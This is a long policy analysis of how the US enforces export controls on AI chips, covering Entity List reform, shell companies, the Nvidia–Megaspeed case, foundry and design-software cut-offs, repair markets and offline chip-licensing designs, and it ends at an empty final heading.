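Congress is considering a bill to make listing faster by changing how the End-User Review Committee works. Representative Ann Wagner introduced the bill, the *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (2026), in March. It does not mention AI chips and would not automatically ban anyone.

The committee's members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the present regulations, they should vote on a proposal within 30 days, but the period begins only when the Commerce official in the chair circulates it. An official who would rather not list a company can therefore delay the vote by holding the proposal back. As introduced, the bill would:

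- let any member submit a proposal directly to the committee, which would have to vote within 30 days of receiving it;
- allow 15 extra days to gather information if both the chair and the member who made the proposal agree;
- allow a longer postponement only if the members are unanimous;
- give each member one vote, and forbid the chair to override the result;
- add a company by majority vote, with a presumption that BIS will refuse licences to supply it, unless most of those who voted for the listing choose a different policy.

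If the Defense Department had intelligence that a Singaporean company was passing servers to a Chinese weapons laboratory, and Commerce wanted to wait because of trade talks, the bill would let Defense force a vote. Defense would need a majority of the committee to win it. But the bill keeps the existing escalation procedures, so a dispute could still go to more senior officials.

The bill also seems to relax the legal test for listing a company. The committee could list a company it decides "is at risk of engaging" in activities contrary to US interests, while the present regulations require a "significant risk" and specific facts. Courts already defer heavily to these decisions, so a company listed on weak evidence would find it even harder to challenge the listing. The looser test might be acceptable if removal were easy, but the bill sets no new voting rule for removals, which would presumably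 still need unanimity.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 44 votes to none on 22 April. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill, S. 4840, on 18 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List*. According to The Lobby News, an earlier bill of the same name passed the House in September 2024 but never left a Senate committee. The current bill will also lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

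It is unclear whether the bill would have stopped Megaspeed sooner. AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), an online news digest, says that Commerce began investigating in 2024 and that American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025. The listing came 17 months after the inspection. A compulsory vote would have helped if the committee's chair was holding back a proposal, but it might only have led to an early rejection if investigators were still trying to find out where the chips had gone.

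### Replacement shell companies

Restrictions that name a company work badly against shell companies, because the owner of a listed one can register another within days, with a different director and bank account. A distributor that checks the new company's name against the Entity List won't find a match. A ban on future shipments also means little to the old company, because its owner may have intended it to place only one order.

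BIS can extend a denial order to people and companies connected with the original offender through ownership, control or a position of responsibility, if necessary to prevent evasion. It can also name a company's aliases. Bot Mutiny reports that BIS's entries for Megaspeed in Singapore and Thailand both include "7Road International". But BIS first has to discover the connection, and a smuggler can hide it by paying a friend or a professional nominee to act as the owner.

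BIS can also list an address, as it has done with several in Hong Kong that many shell companies shared. BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* describes the test for listing as a "high diversion risk" among the parties operating there. Exporters must then check any customer using that address, even one registered the previous day. Smugglers can rent an office elsewhere, and honest companies that share a listed address may lose American suppliers.

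These tools work best against people who need to stay in business under their own names. A distributor with ten years of customers and an Nvidia partnership can't easily start again under a new name. For disposable companies, a supplier's checks on who is paying and where the servers will run are probably more useful than adding more names to a restricted list.

### Affiliates of listed firms

Large companies on the Entity List can get round it more simply by buying through a subsidiary that isn't listed. BIS normally treats a separately incorporated subsidiary as a different company. However, a supplier should treat the subsidiary's connection to a listed parent as a red flag, and must not knowingly send goods to the parent through the subsidiary.

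BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more of them. For example, if one listed company owned 30 percent of a buyer and another owned 25 percent, the buyer was covered because their combined stake was 55 percent. If a single listed company owned 49 percent and no one else involved was listed, the buyer wasn't automatically covered, but the exporter was still meant to treat the stake as a warning sign. An exporter that couldn't establish who owned a customer had to resolve the question or apply for a licence.

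The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and later extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. In its latest notice BIS gives no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents it as part of the same truce. China also suspended its export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, to carry out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). As with ZTE, an enforcement measure became something to bargain with. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will take effect again in January 2027.

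The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for AI chips because advanced chips already need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, whether or not that parent is on a restricted list. The rule would make the most difference where a listed parent is based outside China. Suppose Megaspeed, headquartered in Singapore, set up a wholly owned subsidiary in Japan. If the group had no Chinese ultimate parent, the subsidiary could buy Nvidia servers there without a licence, provided the seller had no reason to expect a violation. With the Affiliates Rule in force, the sale would need a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse.

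The rule also extends restrictions only from a listed company to the companies it owns, not to its parent. BIS listed the Singaporean company Apex Enterprise Solutions alongside Megaspeed, and Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) identifies Apex as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Even with the Affiliates Rule in force, Apex's listing would not restrict Alibaba or its other subsidiaries. To restrict them, the committee would have to list Alibaba itself, which would disrupt far more trade.

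### Suppliers too important to bar

Some companies are so important that cutting them off would seriously harm customers who have broken no rules. TSMC relies on American equipment and software, so a full denial order against it would stop American companies from getting the chips that the controls are supposed to protect. BIS could fine TSMC heavily, but a threat to close it down would not be believable.

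Distributors can have some of the same protection. In October 2025 BIS put Chinese and Hong Kong subsidiaries of Arrow Electronics, one of the world's largest suppliers of electronic components, on the Entity List. It allowed normal business to resume ten days after Arrow took action, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025). A quick reversal can be justified if a company fixes the problem or BIS made a mistake. But a small Hong Kong trader would probably wait much longer for the committee to reconsider, partly because fewer American companies would ask it to hurry.

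Super Micro would be a difficult case if the government found the company itself responsible for its insiders' alleged scheme. The Entity List is for foreign parties, so BIS would have to use a denial order or restrict Super Micro's licences. A complete ban would stop its lawful exports to Europe as well as any diversion through Southeast Asia, and customers would have to find other servers while AI hardware is already in short supply.

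As an option between a fine and a complete ban, BIS can deny only some of a company's export privileges. For example, it could bar a server maker from exporting to Malaysia and Singapore for two years but let it supply Germany. It could also require a government-approved monitor to check every large order from a new reseller, and keep a wider denial order in reserve. A company could survive a limited ban more easily, so the threat that BIS would impose one is more credible.

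## Cut-off from chips, design software and manufacturing

A company can lose its suppliers even if BIS has never put it on a list, because BIS can write privately to the suppliers or a supplier can decide on its own to stop selling. Losing access to design software and foundries would stop a chip designer's work but wouldn't affect a smuggler who resells servers.

### How a company loses its suppliers

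BIS can order a cut-off by putting the customer on the Entity List, which binds every supplier. It can also send a single supplier an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for certain products or customers. BIS doesn't publish these letters, so a customer may find out only when deliveries stop. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) described letters that restricted American supplies to Hua Hong, a large Chinese chip foundry that was not under trade sanctions at the time but was reportedly in line to make AI chips for Huawei. BIS can therefore use these letters for prevention as well as punishment.

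The foreign direct product rule extends this power to factories outside the United States. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover chips made for Huawei with US technology or software, and TSMC stopped taking new orders from the company (Fortune, 2024). TSMC had little choice, because the US government almost never grants a licence to supply Huawei (TechSpot). Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it could no longer get good phone processors and partly because it had sold one of its phone brands.

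A supplier can also stop supplying a customer without being ordered to. Nvidia has no general duty to sell to a particular data centre, and contracts for controlled goods commonly let the seller suspend deliveries if it suspects an export violation. Some also let the seller inspect the goods after delivery. The seller doesn't have to prove its suspicion to a judge before suspending deliveries, although a customer that has already paid may sue to get its money back.

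### Which cut-off hurts whom

| Offender | Loss that would hurt it | Loss it would hardly notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | EDA software, foundry production | Its allocation of Nvidia servers, unless it also trains AI models |
| Reseller or broker | Its next consignment of chips or servers | EDA software, foundry production |
| Data centre | New chips, and support for those it has | EDA software, foundry production |
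| Server maker | Its supply of chips from Nvidia | Foundry production |
| Foundry | Manufacturing equipment and spare parts | Its allocation of Nvidia servers |

Chip designers usually rent EDA software for a few years at a time. The software checks for a valid key before it runs, and the vendor updates it to match each foundry's manufacturing process. A designer that loses its vendor can keep working until the key expires and might then use pirated copies, but these become outdated as manufacturing changes. Losing a foundry is harder to work around because only a handful of companies can make advanced chips.

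Losing access to design software or manufacturing would not hurt a reseller. The Florida company that posed as an estate agency while allegedly smuggling A100s depended on a continuing supply of servers. A data centre operator in Johor would also fear losing that supply. It could keep running its existing chips, but it would struggle to attract customers once its competitors had newer ones.

### Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC

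The 2020 rule cut Huawei off from TSMC, but in 2023 and 2024 Huawei again obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and it must be packaged (connected to memory and enclosed) before it can go into a server. In autumn 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's 910B AI chips and found a TSMC die inside, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025).

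Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. On paper, each die has about a third of an H100's computing capacity, so 2 million would equal roughly 670,000 H100s, before packaging losses. That is about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025, so one front company at a foundry may have been worth as much to China as the entire trade in smuggled Nvidia servers.

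TSMC reacted first, by suspending shipments to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips that could be used for AI and were made with a seven-nanometre or more advanced process. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo had denied doing business with Huawei.

These measures hurt Sophgo badly because it was a chip designer and had lost its foundry. They hurt Huawei much less because it already had the dies and could keep packaging them. The November order also affected every other Chinese company that had AI chips made at TSMC, whether or not it had misled anyone.

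Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC itself might face a fine of $1 billion or more. According to Taiwan News, that figure reflects the usual maximum of twice the transaction value. A $1 billion maximum implies sales of about $500 million, or roughly half a percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue. BIS does not appear to have announced a fine since.

The case against TSMC depends partly on what it knew, because the foreign direct product rule for Huawei applies when the manufacturer knows that Huawei is involved. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. TechSpot cites the view that an order from a company known for its links to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, should have raised suspicions. BIS could also argue that the dies were too powerful to go to any Chinese company without a licence, in which case it would matter less whether TSMC had guessed who the real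 customer was.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025 BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule to stop another company from doing what Sophgo had done. Foundries had relied largely on customers to tell them how powerful a chip would be. The rule makes them presume that a chip needs a licence until a trusted party shows otherwise.

The foundry due diligence rule covers logic chips, which do calculations, if the foundry makes them with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one. To ship one without a licence, the foundry needs a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that BIS has approved or that qualifies as authorised, or from an approved packaging company. A foundry that packages the chip itself can also provide the statement. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* reports that the rule also lowers the transistor count at which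 chips are treated as controlled, from 50 billion to between 30 and 40 billion, depending on the chip's memory and the year of export. Packaging companies matter because they see the finished product, and they can check its transistor count more easily than a customer's promise about how it will use the chip.

Foundries must also complete a vetting form on each designer and report to BIS. An eligible designer must be in Taiwan or a close US ally and not have its headquarters in China. Under these rules, Sophgo could not have vouched for its own dies. TSMC would have needed a licence or a statement from an approved packaging company, and that company would probably have seen that the dies were for AI chips.

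The rule also affects many harmless products. CSIS notes that a 16-nanometre chip far below the AI limits can still be held up if no acceptable party will vouch for it. TSMC reportedly stopped shipping some orders that customers wanted packaged in China, even when BIS had approved the packaging company.

It is also unclear how much of the foundry rule still works. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, told BIS that the rule does not itself require licences. It determines which chips are controlled, and relied on the AI Diffusion Rule to require a licence for them worldwide. Since BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a foundry may have been able to classify a chip as controlled and still ship it to an unfamiliar customer in a third country without a licence.

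John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), raised the same problem in August but thought many chip companies were still applying for licences. He asked BIS to confirm that they need them. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, had complained in June that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies might be able to order custom chips from TSMC, according to the Miami Herald.

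Tom's Hardware reported in *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* that the administration had said it would not enforce the foundry rule. That seems to be a mistake, because the May 2025 announcement was about the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier says the foundry rule remains in effect. The licence requirement behind it is in doubt only for customers outside China, since sending a controlled chip to China needed a licence anyway.

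BIS could have settled this with a paragraph of guidance. On 17 June 2026 it posted questions and answers under a filename beginning "fdd-faqs" ("fdd" is short for foundry due diligence), but the document did not mention the rule, and BIS later renamed the file. Warren also cited a Politico report that the Commerce Department had rejected tighter guidance for chipmakers. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries should close part of the gap, though a front company in Japan might still get through.

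### The suspension of design software in 2025

In late May 2025 BIS sent is-informed letters to the three main vendors of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which required them to get a licence before supplying it to anyone in China. The vendors were Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens, which is German but has a large American EDA business. Together they held most of the Chinese market. Synopsys told its staff to stop sales and services in China and withdrew its financial forecasts, because China had provided about 16 percent of its revenue the year before.

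The letters applied equally to a phone company designing a camera chip and to a supplier of the Chinese military, and did not accuse any customer of diverting chips or breaking a licence. The United States and China had agreed a tariff truce in Geneva earlier that month, and American officials thought China was going back on it by holding up exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. Washington responded by restricting exports that China needed, including EDA software, parts for aircraft engines, and ethane, a raw material for plastics.

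Negotiators met in London in June and agreed on terms. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said publicly that the United States would remove its countermeasures once China delivered the rare earths. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July and the vendors began restoring access, though Chinese chip designers had not changed their conduct in those six weeks or been asked to.

The suspension was therefore a move in a negotiation between governments. It was not a penalty, because there was no offender, no violation and no way for a company to end it by complying. Cadence settled an export case that July, but that case concerned much earlier sales to a Chinese military university.

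The episode showed that cutting off EDA software is technically easy, because three vendors can stop supplying a whole country within days. It also weakened the threat as a deterrent. If a Chinese designer can lose its software because of a dispute over rare earths, obeying the export rules gives it less protection, and it has a reason to look for a Chinese supplier whether or not it obeys them. In October 2025 President Trump threatened controls on "critical software" in another dispute over rare earths, then dropped the idea after a new truce.

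### Nvidia's cut-off of Megaspeed

Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed is the best-documented case of a supplier dropping a customer suspected of diverting AI chips. The Singaporean company has reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its no-sales list the following month.

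IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave senators a different reason for the decision. He said Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found nothing to support the claims of diversion, but some equipment was still in boxes. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, halted shipments after hearing that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team look inside some of the boxes. Both explanations could be true. The inspection may have led to the halt, but Nvidia would have had good reason to examine Megaspeed more closely once federal investigators had asked about it.

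The cut-off was also incomplete. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. That is equivalent to about a sixth of everything Megaspeed is thought to have bought since 2023. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so its own list works only if they follow it too. Super Micro had earlier placed its own hold on Megaspeed, but one of its founders allegedly still arranged an order through another company.

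A BIS restriction would have bound all of these sellers at once, but none came until November 2026. The Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed had stalled after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to a New York Times report cited in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). By mid-November 2026 the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into the company, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

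### Congress and Nvidia's customer checks

Megaspeed became a political scandal in November 2026, when it emerged that Jensen Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang resigned and returned 11 days later. Two House committees questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and questioned Teter for more than nine hours the next day. The Senate Banking Committee held a public hearing on 3 December.

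After the House interviews, members of both parties said nobody at Nvidia seemed responsible for export compliance. *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, who said Huang had named Teter as the person in charge and Teter had then said "it really wasn't him". Brian Mast, the Republican chairman, said Nvidia probably had "controls like a video game chip-making company". He credited Teter with knowing the answers to the committee's questions, and said Teter's answers contradicted Huang's in several places.

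Lawmakers also accused Huang of "willful blindness", as Schifrin (2026) reports in *'Willful blindness'*, while Huang denied a role in important vetting procedures. The phrase has legal weight because it matches part of the EAR's definition of knowledge. Carlson and Huneke (2025), in *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*, note that in 2024 BIS repeated this standard in two sets of guidance and an enforcement action. In December 2024, staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they don't properly investigate signs of diversion and a violation follows.

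Geraghty (2026) argues in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* that, contrary to what Huang's supporters say, the law already required Nvidia to know its buyers. It did for buyers whose orders raised warning signs, but the EAR did not require Nvidia to trace every chip through every reseller. Whether Nvidia broke the law over Megaspeed depends on what its staff saw before June 2025. Those staff have not faced charges.

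At the Senate hearing, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his opening statement, he said Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A senator asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about dropping Megaspeed, and Huang said he didn't know the details.

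Warren said one of the main questions was why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Nvidia had announced changes three days before the hearing. It will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers show BIS what chips they have and where. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, and created a chief compliance officer post that will report to the chief executive and the board. The board had already set up its own committee on export controls.

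These are real improvements, though from a low base. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips at the end of November, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia, despite its size, was looking for its first chief compliance officer in late 2026, which also gives some support to Meeks's complaint.

### Who wants to make cut-off a penalty

Few people have proposed cutting diverters of AI chips off from suppliers as a penalty, and those proposals are brief. The clearest, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would ban buyers who divert chips from getting more. No official or member of Congress appears to have published a detailed plan to deny diverters chip design software.

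One likely reason is that BIS can already cut off design software. EDA software from American vendors is subject to the EAR, so when BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List, Sophgo lost its lawful supply of that software along with everything else subject to the EAR. A new law could make the loss automatic or set its length, but it wouldn't give BIS much new power. The other is that most people accused of diverting AI chips are brokers, who don't design anything.

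The penalty would suit a company that lies to a foundry. If a designer in Singapore told TSMC that its chips were for cars, and they ended up in Huawei's servers, a five-year ban on EDA software and foundry services would probably close the company. Starting again would also be harder than it is for a shell company that resells servers, because a new designer needs engineers and a credible product before a foundry will take its orders. But if the Singaporean company was only a front and Huawei's engineers did the design work, the ban would close the front and the engineers could find another.

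Congress is mostly considering other measures. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes bills that would give lawmakers more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips, and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. The head of one advocacy group gave at least a couple of these up to a 65 percent chance of passing. The equipment restrictions would cut off Chinese foundries to limit China's industry rather than to punish diversion.

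### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Suppliers object that a cut-off costs them money. The amount depends on whether they can sell the same capacity to someone else. Huawei provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020, but its total sales still grew by almost a third that year because other customers wanted its manufacturing capacity. Nvidia is in a similar position today. If it refuses to sell 5,000 chips to a suspicious buyer, it can probably sell them elsewhere within weeks.

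EDA vendors can't make up the loss in this way, because losing one customer doesn't free up software to sell to another. Synopsys told investors in September 2025 that the restrictions, which BIS had lifted by then, had disrupted new design projects in China. It gave this as one of several reasons for weak results, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day.

A more serious objection is that cut-offs help Chinese competitors. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS says Beijing has used earlier controls to justify large investments in chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Shares in Chinese EDA companies rose sharply when news of the May 2025 letters came out. The US government has power over foreign factories only while they need American technology, and each cut-off gives customers a reason to reduce that need.

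This is a strong argument against cutting off a whole country, but a much weaker one against punishing a single offender. A Malaysian data centre that loses its Nvidia allocation won't start designing chips. It might buy Huawei's, but Huawei can't yet make enough for China. The danger is that honest customers will start to fear being cut off too, and the 2025 suspension gave them reason to.

### Innocent customers and private judges

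A cut-off can harm people who had nothing to do with the diversion. If Nvidia stops supplying a cloud company in Johor because a manager sold 80 chips to a broker, a hospital that rents computing power from that company may be unable to expand its service. This is a reason to stop new sales before withdrawing support for the machines the hospital already uses, so that it has time to move.

A customer cut off by its supplier also has nobody to appeal to. Nvidia can drop a small reseller over a rumour, and the reseller may never learn why. When chips are scarce, a vendor could use compliance as an excuse to move stock to a customer it prefers.

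Evidence from 2026 suggests that vendors are more likely to be too lenient with large customers. Megaspeed had spent billions of dollars on Nvidia's products, and Nvidia's lawyer intervened in the government's inquiry into it. Teter also told the House committee that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for selling H200s to China. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comment, and Teter then presented the Chinese companies' position to US agencies. Nvidia was advocating for its customers, as suppliers normally do, but this is awkward when it is also supposed to police them.

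Vendors still see warning signs before BIS does, because they take the orders and send engineers to the sites. A sensible rule would let them suspend sales to a suspicious customer at once but require them to tell BIS within a few days. BIS would then either extend the suspension to all suppliers or let sales resume. Under such a rule, BIS would have learned of Super Micro's February 2025 hold on Megaspeed three months before investigators asked Nvidia for its records.

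## Withholding firmware, support and permission to run

When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the chips already in Megaspeed's data centres kept working. A manufacturer can affect chips after delivery by refusing to repair them or update their software, or by designing them to slow down or stop unless they regularly receive permission to run. Nvidia says it refuses both repairs and updates for diverted chips. No manufacturer appears to have built a permission system for export control into its AI chips, although engineers have worked out how one could work.

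| Measure | What the holder of a diverted chip loses | When it starts to hurt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing repairs and support | Warranty replacements, official parts and engineers' help | When something breaks | In use |
| Refusing firmware and driver updates | Security fixes and compatibility with new AI software | After months or years | In use, but much of the software is free to download |
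| Requiring a renewable licence on the chip | Full speed, or the ability to compute at all | When the current licence runs out, perhaps within days | A design |

### Repairs and support

General Prohibition Ten already forbids Nvidia to service a chip it knows has been diverted, although BIS's May 2026 guidance did not order data centres to stop servicing their chips. Sending a replacement is also an export, so Nvidia would need a licence to ship a new H100 to Shenzhen even if it knew nothing about the chip being replaced. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Elsewhere, Nvidia usually replaces faulty chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years.

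Nvidia presents the loss of support as a serious penalty. In 2025 it called running restricted chips without its approved hardware, software and support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". In 2026 it again warned that diverted products would get "no service, support, or updates", according to *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* (Tom's Hardware).

Independent repairers have made the penalty much lighter. Repairing Nvidia's chips is legal in China, and Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* describes businesses that fix up to 500 banned chips a month. Workshops in Shenzhen replace fans and trace faults in memory and circuit boards. One charges $1,400 to $2,800 a chip, and another charges about 10 percent of the retail price. The workshops can't repair a cracked die, but that fault is relatively rare.

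By a rough calculation, this costs the owner little. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and chip memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. If every interruption meant a broken chip, which is probably too pessimistic, about 9 percent would break in a year. If each repair cost 10 percent of the chip's retail price, the yearly bill would be less than 1 percent of what the chips cost. That won't deter buyers who are already paying a smuggler's mark-up, and Epoch AI's estimate of the size of the trade suggests that it hasn't deterred them so far.

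Refusing support probably matters more for the newest machines, which pack dozens of chips into one liquid-cooled rack and are harder to maintain without the manufacturer's engineers. Support requests can also help investigators. If Nvidia sold a server to a company in Malaysia and somebody in Hong Kong asks for help with a server that has the same serial number, Nvidia has a good reason to ask how it got there.

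### Firmware and drivers

An AI chip needs firmware and a driver, which is the software that a server's operating system uses to control the chip. Losing updates has no immediate effect, because the installed versions keep working. Within a few months the owner starts to miss security fixes, which Nvidia publishes several times a year. After some years, new AI programs may require a newer driver than the owner has.

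That can take a long time. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017 and supported it in new versions of CUDA, its programming platform, until 2025. A smuggled H100 that got no more updates would fall behind sooner, but it could keep running its existing programs until it broke. An AI developer that wants to use the latest techniques would be affected before a company that runs the same model every day.

Withholding software is hard because Nvidia posts its drivers and CUDA on public web pages. An operator in Shenzhen can download them or get a copy from someone abroad, and the driver does not check whether the chip reached its owner lawfully. Posting the software doesn't obviously break General Prohibition Ten, because Nvidia has no particular diverted chip in mind. The EAR also generally exempt software that a company has published for anyone to use and pass on.

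Firmware for complete servers is sometimes available only to registered customers, but one of them can copy it for many others. An H100 checks that Nvidia signed its firmware before it starts, which blocks altered versions but not a genuine update copied from another customer.

Nvidia could make software downloads conditional on a chip's serial number and refuse them for chips it believes were diverted. This would be a nuisance for universities and cloud companies, which install drivers automatically on thousands of machines. Refusing downloads would also leave some computers open to known attacks, including computers whose users had no idea where the chips came from. The measure would still fail if the software, once downloaded, worked on any chip. To prevent that, permission to run the software has to be tied to one chip and expire.

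### How offline licensing works

Offline licensing stops a chip from computing unless it has a current digital licence. This licence is a small file, unrelated to the export licences that BIS issues. The chip needs no internet connection, since its owner can fetch the file and load it. Researchers at the think tanks RAND and CNAS outlined the idea in January 2024. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, then worked out a simple version that a manufacturer might be able to add to existing chips through a firmware update.

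Suppose a cloud company in Penang owns 2,000 chips with this firmware. Petrie's design would work as follows:

1. The company sends the regulator the identity number of every chip, through a website or even by email. The regulator can also ask where the chips are and what they are for.
2. If the regulator approves, it creates a licence for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a chip works. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key. The manufacturer's servers can deliver it.
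3. The chip makes four checks. The identity number must be its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must make sense, and the signature must match the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
4. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records its number and starts work. A meter counts down the allowance as the chip runs.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it has none, it reports an error and computes nothing until somebody supplies one.

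The running time a licence allows is simple to work out:

**running time = allowed clock cycles ÷ clock speed**

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 running at a realistic 1.8 billion cycles a second would use them up in nearly six and a half days.

Shorter licences let a regulator stop diverted chips sooner, but the hardware limits how short they can be. The safest place to record used licence numbers is memory that the chip can write only once, and Petrie thinks there may be room for only tens or hundreds of entries. With space for 100 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last about 18 days. The chip also loses the rest of its current licence when it is switched off, so a power cut on the second day would waste 16 days of permission and one of the 100 spaces. Petrie suggests that a chip without suitable memory could instead request fresh approval every time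 it starts, which avoids the limit but makes the system more complicated.

Petrie would have a regulator decide on each licence, because a manufacturer, wanting to avoid bad publicity, might approve too many. Several regulators could also share the decision, with each licence needing signatures from, say, two-thirds of them.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a review by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, describes a broader range of designs. Besides clock cycles, the meter could count arithmetic operations, energy use or data moved to memory, and comparing several meters would make tampering easier to notice. When a licence expires, the chip could run at reduced capacity instead of stopping. The review does not settle how long licences should last, who should issue them or how to operate the system across hundreds of thousands of chips.

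### Withholding renewal after an inspection

A licence doesn't show where a chip is. If the Penang company secretly sent 500 of its chips to Shenzhen, it could keep requesting licences for all 2,000 and forward the licence files for those 500. Offline licensing therefore needs inspections or some form of location verification.

Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced to check every chip's identity using its own cryptographic key, and can verify only 1,500. The regulator stops signing licences for the identity numbers of the 500 missing chips and continues to renew the rest. The missing chips run until they have used up their current allowance and any licences the company has saved. Petrie suggests limiting such stockpiles by making owners prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

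This would have helped in two of the best-known cases. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could carry real serial-number stickers, but they couldn't have answered a cryptographic challenge. When Nvidia couldn't find some 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, a regulator could have withheld licences for those chips alone, while the other 86,000 or so kept running. If the missing chips were in boxes in another warehouse, as Nvidia's later account might suggest, Megaspeed would have lost little and could have had them licensed again as soon as it showed where they were. By contrast, putting Megaspeed on the Entity List restricted all its future purchases.

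Automatic renewal would work faster, but it can also stop chips that have not been diverted. PowerCATS, an earlier design that Rajaraman and colleagues set out to improve, erases a chip's key after a failed location check, so the chip cannot start again. Any such check occasionally fails a legitimate chip. If this happened independently in one of every thousand checks, a legitimate chip checked hourly would have a 63 percent chance of being permanently disabled within six weeks.

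The team's own design, 5G CATS, suspends a chip that fails a check only until it next passes, and flags it for attention if it fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. A compliant chip would be flagged in about one in a million runs of 1,000 checks. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, though, about ten would fail every round, and even brief halts could interrupt a job that uses the whole cluster. If each permission covered three checks, a chip would stop only after three failures in a row, which has about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. The design, which the team has so far tested only in simulation, needs a 5G radio in the same package as the chip.

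### What manufacturers have deployed

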